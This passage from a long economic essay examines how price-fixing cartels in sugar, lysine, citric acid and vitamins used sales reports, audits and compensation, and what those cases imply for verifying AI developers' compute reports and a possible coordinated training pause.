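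When firms don't always notice an invasion, they need some information about each other, but not too much. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, two firms find it equally hard to keep their agreement when they know everything about each other's markets and when they know nothing, and easier when they know something in between. The best amount of information is smaller when demand changes slowly, because an invader can then infer more about this month's demand from last month's figures.

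Some cartels went to considerable trouble to keep members' figures private. The producers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table, and each secretly added its own sales, so they saw only the total. In plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene, members sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that these cartels were plainly illegal anyway, so legal caution can't easily explain the secrecy. They found only weak statistical evidence that cartels with home markets were more likely to share totals, and they don't rule out other explanations. A firm might have feared that rivals would use its figures against it if the cartel collapsed.

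The sugar refiners also refused to share individual sales, but they don't fit the model well. They had no agreement to stay out of each other's territory, and secret discounts were hard to detect. They also circulated total deliveries for each state, which would have helped a refiner choose where to cut its price. American's size more easily explains its refusal. Sugaya and Wolitzky themselves list the sugar study among those that support the conventional view of transparency.

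### Observations that would separate the accounts

The four models with sales reports predict different responses to the same figures.

| What the figures show | Harrington and Skrzypacz | Awaya and Krishna | Spector | Chan and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms sold unusually little | Breakdown becomes more likely | No response | No response | Breakdown becomes more likely |
| One firm took customers from the others | It pays the others | Breakdown becomes more likely | It gives up sales for a time | It pays the others, and breakdown becomes more likely |
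| Later figures contradict a report | Not in the model | Not in the model | Price war | Not in the model |

If price wars tended to follow slumps that left market shares unchanged, this would support Harrington and Skrzypacz or Chan and Zhang over the other two. To test this, researchers would need cartel members' prices and their monthly sales reports, such as the scorecards that Mimoto kept for the lysine producers.

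Evidence from a boom would help to distinguish Harrington and Skrzypacz's model from Chan and Zhang's. Suppose every firm exceeds its target, one by much more than the rest. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model that firm pays the others, while in Chan and Zhang's nobody pays, because nobody's profit is low. The steel agreement of 1926 fined any country that exceeded its quota, however much the others produced, which is closer to Harrington and Skrzypacz's model.

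Spector's explanation requires reliable figures to arrive eventually, so it can't apply to a cartel that exchanged reports for years without any prospect of checking them, but Awaya and Krishna's could. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory predicts that if a cartel with home markets shares individual figures, invasions will be concentrated in the markets where those figures show strong demand.

Laboratory experiments could vary these conditions directly, but they would have to separate the effect of sales reports from the effect of talking in general. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found that credible threats made before play supported collusion most effectively, and that promises helped too. The chance to renegotiate also made collusion easier, contrary to some theories but in line with Placé's notes. When Cooper and Kühn limited the messages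 players could send, credible threats disappeared, even though the permitted messages included threats of punishment. An experiment that let players send only sales figures would therefore be a fairer test of whether the reports themselves help.

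## How well the schemes worked and how they ended

A cartel succeeds if it keeps the price above what the same firms would charge without an agreement. Of the four cases, success is easiest to measure in sugar, because raw sugar makes up most of the cost of refining and the trade press published its price every week.

### The sugar refiners' margins

Genesove and Mullin found that the Sugar Institute doubled the refiners' Lerner index within a year. The index is the margin of price over marginal cost, as a share of price. They calculated the margin on 100 pounds of refined sugar by taking its list price and subtracting the price of the 107.5 pounds of raw sugar needed to make it, plus 60 cents for all other costs that rise with output.

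The remaining margin averaged 17 cents per hundred pounds from 1925 to 1927, or about 3 percent of the price. From 1928 to 1930 it was 20 to 25 cents higher, and the Lerner index, which is the margin as a share of the price, rose to between 7 and 9 percent. Refiners on the Atlantic coast produced about 9 percent less than before, but their profits over variable cost doubled.

These figures use list prices, which many buyers didn't pay. If the secret concessions on 30 percent of the refiners' sugar in 1927 averaged 10 cents, the true margin that year was 3 cents lower than the list margin, and the Institute would have raised the true margin by up to 3 cents more than the list margin. The measured increase is therefore a minimum, unless refiners gave more secret discounts after 1927 than before. Placé's notes contain no sign that they did.

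How close the refiners came to a monopoly depends on the benchmark. In the simplest theory, a monopolist's Lerner index is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity for American cane sugar was about 1.75 between 1890 and 1914, which gives an index of 57 percent. No refiner could have set a price that high in 1928 without losing its customers to beet sugar and imports. The two economists preferred to compare the Institute with American in 1892, when American had 92 percent of the market and an index of 11 percent. The Institute reached about three-quarters of the monopoly level by that standard. This comparison somewhat overstates the Institute's success, because American may also have held its price down to discourage new refiners.

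Producers outside the Institute took advantage of the higher price. Foreign refined sugar, nearly all of it from Cuba, made up about half a percent of American consumption until 1926. Its share reached 2.5 percent in 1927, before the Institute began work, then rose to 6 percent in 1928 and almost 15 percent in 1933. Beet sugar's average share also rose, from 15.4 percent in the four years before the Institute to 17.7 percent in the four years after, but it varied too much from year to year to attribute the rise to the Institute.

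### The end of the Sugar Institute

The Justice Department sued the Sugar Institute in March 1931. Judge Mack ruled against the Institute in 1934, and the Supreme Court did so in 1936. The Court allowed refiners to announce their prices in advance but barred them from acting together to hold one another to those prices. Holding refiners to their announced prices had been the Institute's main purpose, and the members dissolved it.

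Neither cheating nor imports had broken the agreement by then. The margin peaked at 56 cents in 1934, the year the Sugar Act cut the foreign share to 11 percent. Prosecution ended the Institute, but the margin did not return to its 1920s level and still averaged about 41 cents from 1937 to 1940. The limits on imports may have supported the price by that time, or the refiners may have learned to do without the Institute. Either way, the Institute's trading rules may not explain the whole margin even in the Institute's last years.

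### Prices and overcharges in the 1990s

Buyers who sue a cartel have to estimate the overcharge, the difference between the price they paid and the price they would have paid without the agreement. They can observe only the price they paid.

The estimated overcharge on lysine depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In June 1992 the producers set out to raise the North American price from $0.70 a pound to $1.05. If $0.70 was the normal competitive price, a buyer who paid $1.05 lost 35 cents a pound. But ADM had entered the market only the year before with a very large new plant, so $0.70 may have been the low point of a price war. If the price would have recovered to $0.85 without the cartel, the buyer lost only 20 cents a pound.

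ADM's $70 million American fine for fixing lysine prices suggests a rough minimum of $35 million for the harm, because price-fixing fines above $10 million were then capped at twice the gain or loss from the offence. ADM negotiated the fine, however, and no court tested the figure.

The European Commission found that citric acid prices rose by about 40 percent between March 1991 and mid-1993. Such comparisons can exaggerate a cartel's effect, because firms often start a cartel when prices are unusually low. The vitamin producers, for example, were accusing each other of aggressive pricing just before they began to collude.

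The best price and cost data are for vitamins, because the buyers' expert witness, the economist Douglas Bernheim, obtained Hoffmann-La Roche's internal records. Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, used his report to study vitamins A, C and E and beta-carotene. The price of vitamin C rose by more than 30 percent during the cartel, while Hoffmann-La Roche's unit cost hardly changed. Prices of the other three vitamins were also much higher in the 1990s than in the 1980s, while their production costs stayed nearly constant. In most of the longer-lived vitamin cartels, prices took six to eight years to peak and typically rose by 50 to 90 percent.

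The vitamin C producers' shares of their combined sales stayed close to their quotas, despite the quarrels with Takeda. This is good evidence that the quotas restrained them, but it doesn't prove that every member reported honestly. If Hoffmann-La Roche took its figures for rivals from the cartel's own reports, its records would miss any sales that the rivals hid.

Igami and Sugaya estimate that the vitamin C cartel cost American buyers $265 million, against Bernheim's estimate of $190 million. They think Bernheim's figure is lower partly because he counted only the largest buyers. He also left out the vitamin C that customers would have bought at a lower price, which Igami and Sugaya estimate at almost 18 percent of the volume actually sold. Worldwide, buyers lost $895 million and the producers gained $336 million, a net loss of $559 million.

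Both estimates compare the cartel with ordinary competition among a few large firms, in which prices are already well above cost. In the years that Igami and Sugaya treat as competitive, vitamin C sold for an average of $11.21 a kilogram and cost Hoffmann-La Roche an average of $5.55 to make. In the cartel years, the average price was $13.61 and the average cost was $6.28. A buyer who compared the cartel price with cost would claim $7.33 a kilogram, while one who compared it with the average competitive price would claim $2.40.

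The parties to the vitamins lawsuits also disagreed about which years were competitive, including whether the producers had begun to collude before the period covered by their guilty pleas (Marshall, Marx and Raiff 2007). If they had, using the inflated prices from those earlier years as a benchmark would make the estimated overcharge too low. Igami and Sugaya therefore leave out 1985 to 1988, when buyers suspected an earlier vitamin C cartel.

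### From lysine to vitamins

The lysine cartel ended when FBI agents searched ADM's offices on 27 June 1995. The other producers began pleading guilty in 1996. ADM pleaded guilty that October, paid a $100 million fine covering both lysine and citric acid, and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. In 1998 a jury convicted three ADM executives, including Mark Whitacre, who had been an FBI informant.

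Prosecution ended the lysine cartel. At the time, Sewon was still selling more than its quota, but the members were meeting and comparing sales figures, and they had already survived the low prices of 1993.

The end of the citric acid cartel is harder to explain. The Commission could prove its existence only until May 1995, a month before the search of ADM. The members were losing customers to Chinese exporters and had agreed to undercut those exporters to win back particular buyers. The cartel may have been failing already, or the search may have prevented its next meeting. ADM's cooperation then exposed the other members, which pleaded guilty in the United States over the next two years.

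Hoffmann-La Roche admitted its part in the citric acid cartel in 1997 and went on fixing the price of vitamins. One of its executives later pleaded guilty to lying to American investigators in 1997 to conceal the vitamins cartels. In January 1999 Rhône-Poulenc applied for amnesty under a Justice Department programme that spares the first cartel member to confess. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF then pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $725 million between them. The European Commission later fined cartel members about €110 million for lysine, €135 million for citric acid and €855 million for vitamins.

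Hoffmann-La Roche helped organise cartels in 16 vitamin products. According to Igami and Sugaya, ten of them ran smoothly until prosecution was imminent. The other six, including vitamin C, collapsed in 1994 or 1995 without any intervention by the authorities.

### Why the vitamin C cartel collapsed

Igami and Sugaya's model assumes that a member can exceed its quota for three months before the others find out, after which all the firms return to competition for good. The delay is three months because the vitamin producers met every quarter and checked each other's reports against customs statistics. The statistics were informative because each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country. A firm's incentive to collude is the value of keeping to its quota minus the value of cheating, and the cartel is stable only if this is positive for every member.

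To calculate these values, Igami and Sugaya estimated demand and each firm's costs from the years without a cartel. They used these estimates in their model to predict the price a perfectly disciplined cartel would have charged. The actual price of vitamin C was lower in 1991 but reached the predicted level by the spring of 1993. This match supports the model because the estimates used no prices from the cartel years.

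For vitamins A and E and beta-carotene, the incentive to collude stayed clearly positive until 1999. For vitamin C it probably turned negative in 1995, the year the cartel collapsed. Sugaya, quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*, says collusion is hard to sustain when future prospects look poor. Chinese producers had a cheaper process that a government laboratory had developed in the 1980s, and more than 20 firms had entered by 1995. The cartel had set its 1995 quotas on the assumption that outside supply would stop growing. Growth in world demand slowed at about the same time. In the simulations, the cartel survives either the continued growth in outside supply or the slowdown in demand growth alone, and fails only when both occur.

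In the model, Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest member, had the most reason to leave in 1995. Its costs were $3 to $5 a kilogram lower than its partners', and a cost advantage matters more in a small market. For example, if two firms have costs of $6 and $9 a kilogram and buyers will pay up to $24 for the first kilogram, the lower-cost firm gets 64 percent of sales under the model's version of competition. If outsiders take enough business to lower that maximum to $18, its share rises to 71 percent, so a quota fixed at its old share holds it back more than before. If all members had had equal costs, the vitamin C cartel in the model would never have broken down.

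This part of the explanation is based more on the model than on documents. Igami and Sugaya quote threats from Takeda and from the European producers as a group, but no exchange they quote shows Hoffmann-La Roche leaving first.

The timing also depends on how much the firms valued future profits, and the baseline assumes that a dollar of next year's profit was worth 80 cents to them today. With a much lower value, the vitamin C cartel would have been unstable almost from the start, and with a much higher one it would have survived past 1995. The contrast between vitamin C and the other three is more convincing than the timing, because the same assumption gives the right outcome for all four. The model also has to assume that the producers badly underestimated how fast Chinese exports would grow, because they would have had no reason to form the cartel if they had foreseen it.

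Monthly checks would have helped the vitamin C cartel only a little more than quarterly ones. In Igami and Sugaya's model, shortening the delay in detecting a violation from three months to one slightly raised the incentive to collude. Lengthening it to a year made collusion impossible, so annual audits alone would not have held the cartel together.

The table compares the four cases, with vitamin C separate from vitamins A and E because it ended differently.

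| Cartel | Main rule | Members' reports | Outside checks | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Uniform trading terms | Weekly production and deliveries; sales only for a time | Investigators, audits of some stocks | None | Lerner index more than doubled; prosecution ended it |
| Lysine | Quotas in tons | Monthly sales | Auditors, from whom one member hid sales | Buy-ins | Price gains partly lost by 1993; prosecution ended it |
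| Citric acid | Quotas as market shares | Monthly sales | Swiss auditors, trade association totals | Buy-backs, after long bargaining | Prices up about 40%; cause of the end unclear |
| Vitamins A and E | Quotas as market shares | Monthly sales | Customs statistics | Slower sales, then purchases | High prices for nearly a decade; prosecution ended it |
| Vitamin C | Quotas from 1990 shares | Sales compared quarterly | Customs statistics | Demanded from Takeda, but the members cut quotas instead | Prices up more than 30%; collapsed under outside supply and weak demand |

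The table can't show which device made some cartels last longer than others. The cartels in vitamins A and E lasted more than twice as long as the one in vitamin C, although they had similar schemes and several of the same members. There were larger differences between their markets than between their methods.

### What breaks cartels

Larger samples also suggest that cheating is not the main danger to cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of earlier studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that many cartels survive. Members sometimes cheated, but new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement to changing conditions caused more trouble.

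Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted eight years on average, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how likely a cartel was to end in a given year if it had lasted until then. They treated intervention by the authorities separately from what they call natural death, through cheating, disagreement or entry.

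About a third of the cartels compensated members whose sales differed from their allocations, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that used trade associations were also less likely to die naturally, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Levenstein and Suslow write that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." A price war may break up a cartel by destroying the trust it needs, but a cartel that is already failing also has more cheating to punish. The sugar refiners' mild treatment of offenders is consistent with both explanations.

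The result for compensation has a similar problem, since members who get on well may find it easier to agree on payments. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, which used language differences to correct for such effects, concluded that sales reports combined with compensation cut the risk of breakup to less than a seventh of what it would otherwise have been. That effect is very large, and the paper is preliminary. The paper also notes that another study of European cartels, by De in 2010, found no effect of compensation on how long cartels lasted.

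Impatience also breaks cartels, as the theory predicts. In Levenstein and Suslow's international sample, members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, but changes in market interest rates had no visible effect. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) covers more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and these broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The results may differ because the American sample covers five decades, including periods of much higher rates.

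The risk of a cartel ending from any cause rose significantly after 1995, when authorities began to pursue international cartels seriously. The threat of prosecution may therefore help end even cartels that authorities never catch, because a member that expects an investigation has less future profit to lose if the cartel collapses.

### The cartels nobody caught

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught, which are unlikely to be typical. A cartel that lasts longer gives the authorities more time to find it. If they have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering any active cartel, and half of all cartels last two years and half last ten, they will catch 19 percent of the short ones and 65 percent of the long ones. More than three-quarters of the cartels they catch will be long-lived, which makes collusion look more durable than it is.

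Other biases work in the opposite direction. Prosecution cuts short some cartels that would have continued for years, and the most successful ones may never be discovered, especially if compensation prevents the quarrels that send members to the prosecutor. Cartels that keep scorecards and minutes also leave more evidence, so convicted cartels probably exchange more reports than cartels in general.

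Failed attempts are even harder to find. Hoffmann-La Roche told BASF that it had been trying to raise vitamin prices for four or five years before the vitamin C cartel began, with little success. We know about this only because the authorities uncovered a later attempt that worked. A group of firms that tried to exchange sales figures, caught each other lying and gave up would probably have left no record.

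This problem only partly applies to the Sugar Institute, because it operated openly and nobody had to discover it. But its inner workings are known largely by luck. Placé testified at the trial that he regularly destroyed his notes.

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers see the groups that fail to collude as well as those that succeed. Levenstein and Suslow cite experiments in which communication made cooperation more common and more stable. Players could also coordinate without talking when one solution was obvious, but less well if that solution seemed unfair or inefficient. Cartel members of very different sizes, such as Ajinomoto and Cheil, rarely have an obvious and fair way to divide a market, so they have more need to talk.

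Cooper and Kühn's experiment with free and restricted messages supports the same conclusion. But their players could see what the others had done, so the results provide very little evidence about whether players would report their sales truthfully if they could hide them.

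## What the cartel cases imply for AI developers' compute reports and outside verification

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, said it expected to slow down or pause its most advanced work if its rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that a 2023 open letter asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

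If AI developers agreed to limit or pause training, each might doubt that the others were complying, just as a cartel member might doubt that its rivals are charging the agreed price. Could self-reports and outside checks show that each developer complied? Developers would probably report training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

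In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he also likens a limit on AI systems that improve themselves to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The comparisons below with the sugar refiners and the chemical cartels are inferences from the cartel record, not claims by AI developers or researchers.

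### Laws, pledges and proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also document how much compute and time the training took. The Commission can demand these records and fine a developer that supplies false information up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

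This duty applies to one model at a time. A developer that has trained nothing above the threshold files nothing, so the Commission can't tell whether it has complied or concealed a run. The sugar refiners noticed a missing report at once because each refiner owed one every week. An agreement on training could require monthly reports even from developers with nothing to declare. A developer with a hidden run would then have to lie. The refiners often refused to report but almost never lied.

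Illinois's SB 315 includes audit requirements for AI developers, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions.

Other checks depend on pledges. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

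Later that month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not name a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The accord and the evaluator pledges set no limit on training compute.

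In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation to slow development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

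*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. Other researchers have proposed ways to verify compute from the chips themselves.

### What a developer says about its own training

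In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

Anthropic's statement has some legal backing. In October, the company had told investors in its stock market listing documents about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did move something. A lysine producer that gave Mimoto a false figure risked only the other members' anger. Developers could make their compute reports more credible by putting them in documents where lying is already punishable by law.

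Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies.

The sugar refiners used an exception for small shipments to hide freight concessions until they all switched to delivered prices. A ban on all internal use of a new model would likewise be easier to check than one that depends on the purpose of the work, but it would also stop the safety research that developers want the extra time for.

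### If outsiders knew the number of chips

Large training runs need many specialised chips, and a few companies design most of them, so outsiders might be able to estimate how many exist. Suppose they estimate 1,000,000 and the developers together report 960,000. If the estimate is exact, somebody has hidden 40,000 chips, but as in the cartel model with a known total, the shortfall doesn't show who.

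An estimate with a margin of error proves much less.

| Error in the estimate | True number of chips | Chips missing from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Up to 1% | 990,000 to 1,010,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| Up to 5% | 950,000 to 1,050,000 | 0 to 90,000 |

With an error of up to 5 percent, the figures are consistent both with every developer telling the truth and with 90,000 chips being missing. Even 40,000 missing chips would matter. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 achieves in training, together they would reach the EU's threshold in about a week and ten times that amount in about ten weeks.

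In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, a low total makes the whole cartel more likely to break down. Developers that copied this rule would sometimes all go back to unrestricted training because of a mistaken estimate. To avoid that, they would have to accept any total above 950,000 chips. If the estimate were correct, one of them could hide 50,000 chips without consequences.

Records of chip sales would be more useful than a total because they show who bought the chips. An inspector could compare each developer's report with its purchases, much as a sugar auditor could check a refiner's report against its raw sugar. The comparison would be less exact for chips because developers rent computing from other companies, so the buyer of a chip is often not its user. Raw sugar also turns into refined sugar at a nearly constant ratio, while a chip can be used to train a model or answer customers'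 questions, or can stand idle. The number of chips therefore limits how much training a developer could have done but doesn't show how much training it actually did.

### Showing that no other training took place

A developer's records of its reported training runs can't prove that it carried out no others, just as a firm's invoices can't prove that it made no other sales. To rule out other runs, an inspector would have to account for how the developer used all its chips.

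Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips for 90 days, which makes 18 million chip-days. It documents 6 million for training and 11 million for customers, small experiments and repairs. The undocumented 1 million chip-days are less than 6 percent of the total, but at the speed assumed above, they would be enough for a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to account for more than 98 percent of the chips' time.

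Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way around this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they hold in memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to an inspector how it trained the model in a snapshot.

Random sampling would make this much stronger than an audit of invoices, because the inspector would choose what to examine. In the example, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up 1.6 percent of the chips' time. By the formula Stigler applied to secret discounts, 300 random snapshots would have about a 99 percent chance of catching that run at least once, so the inspector wouldn't need to account for every chip-day.

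An inspector could sample only the chips he knew about, just as the sugar accountants could count only declared stocks. Shavit therefore also proposes tracking chips from the manufacturer onwards, so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or lack serious testing.

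### The evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's first evaluators with employee-like access came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

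METR can therefore see much more than the Sugar Institute's accountants, who could count only the stocks a refiner let them count. It can also publish, which gives it some protection if Anthropic disagrees with its conclusions. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

The refiners struggled to find an investigator everyone considered neutral. AI developers choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that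 Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. It also mentions an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than funding its own evaluator, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). But an evaluator that depended on a common fund, as AC-Treuhand did, might hesitate to publish a finding that could end the agreement.

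Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy for evaluator shopping, where a company looks for the most lenient auditor. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that, under the federal legislation Anthropic recommends, a rating and assignment system would match evaluators with developers. Godchaux's quarrel over Patterson might have been shorter if neither Godchaux nor its accusers could have chosen the investigator.

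Outside verifiers may also lack the right skills. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Checking compute would need different skills, such as comparing training logs with purchases of chips and electricity. An organisation that is good at testing models may have little experience of this, just as Haskins and Sells had no experience with consignment stocks.

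Because the accord and the evaluator pledges are voluntary, a developer can also withdraw its consent, as Godchaux did. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its outside assessors. That month it dismissed three employees and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

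Whoever is right, an evaluator needs employees who feel free to talk. The refiners learned of most cheating from invoices, brokers and customers. A secret training run has no customers until the developer releases the model, so employees may be the only people who know about it.

### Who may see the figures

The largest AI developers, like American Sugar Refining in the sugar trade, would reveal the most and learn the least from sharing reports. A rival that knew how much compute a developer was using could guess how capable the developer's next model would be and when it would be ready. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

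The same information can be both valuable intellectual property and essential evidence of a model's risks, so evaluators have had to negotiate over what they can disclose. Shortly before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

Publishing only totals, as the Sugar Institute did, would hide little about each developer's compute if few developers contributed to them. But developers that had agreed on a ceiling would need less information than a cartel that had to calculate compensation. An auditor could check each developer's figures and tell the others only whether it had stayed below the ceiling.

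Keeping developers' plans secret from their rivals might also make the agreement more stable. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that information about rivals can help a firm decide where to cheat. A developer that knew its rivals' plans in detail could work out when a secret training run would give it the greatest lead.

### Compensation for training too much

Nobody seems to have proposed that developers who exceed a training limit should compensate those who stay under it. The proposals by Amodei and by Alaga and Schuett rely instead on disclosure, testing and stopping work.

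Compensation suits a cartel because cheating takes profit from the other members, and money can replace it. A developer that trained a dangerous model could harm people outside the agreement, and paying its rivals would not make the model safer. Giving them computing time instead could let them train more too. Payments based on reported compute would also give every developer a reason to understate it, as buy-ins gave the lysine producers a reason to understate their sales.

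Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one developer's model fails a test, the other developers must also stop work on similar models. This makes honest reporting less damaging without any payment. If the developer had to stop alone, it would lose ground to its rivals and might hide the result. However, a developer that had fallen behind might exaggerate a danger to hold back the leaders, so someone independent would have to confirm the failure.

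### Where the comparison fails

The refiners could let many cheats go unpunished because a few secret discounts cost them little. With a single training run, however, a developer could do the harm that an AI agreement was meant to prevent. An arrangement that catches most violations might therefore be good enough for a cartel but inadequate for AI.

Cheating by AI developers also has to be discovered sooner than cheating in a cartel. A vitamin producer that was over its quota at a quarterly meeting could still make up for it. In the earlier example, 40,000 hidden chips reached the EU's threshold in a week, so quarterly reports could expose the run only after it had finished. Quarterly reports might be frequent enough for Amodei's waiting period, since a developer would break that rule by putting a finished model to work, which takes time.

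Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A ton of lysine in 1994 was the same as a ton in 1992, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount they need halves every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ FLOP in three years. Anthropic therefore proposes reviewing the legal thresholds every year and eventually basing them on capabilities. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute.

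Capability thresholds would make compliance harder to establish. An inspector can count chips, but developers and evaluators may disagree about what a test result means. The refiners had similar disputes over whether "free on board" included loading, even though they could agree on what Federal had done.

Outside competition threatens both cartels and agreements among AI developers. The vitamin C cartel collapsed after Chinese producers took its customers, although its members kept close to their quotas. An agreement among American developers would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on chip exports to China partly for this reason. The vitamin producers could not ask their governments to keep necessary equipment from Chinese factories.

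Governments can also enforce an agreement openly. A regulator can inspect a developer without its consent, fine it for a false report and protect employees who report violations. The sugar refiners sought some of these powers in their 1933 code.

The purpose of the agreement may matter most. A cartel succeeds at its customers' expense, while a limit on dangerous training could protect people who have no dealings with the developers. But such a limit could also raise prices or keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

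### Antitrust law

A verified pause might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn agreements to restrict output per se, without considering the justification. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

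According to Felstead, the risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

The features that would make a pause effective, such as commitments, verification and penalties, would also help prove that an agreement existed. Anthropic's announcement that it had postponed its training resembles the price announcements the Supreme Court allowed sugar refiners to make. An agreement by several developers to enforce one another's postponements would be closer to the joint enforcement the Court prohibited.

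A shared auditor could also face legal trouble. Its position would be similar to AC-Treuhand's only if the pause itself were illegal, but it could hardly claim not to know the purpose of its work.

Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. Even so, developers would risk triple damages and years of litigation, including class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

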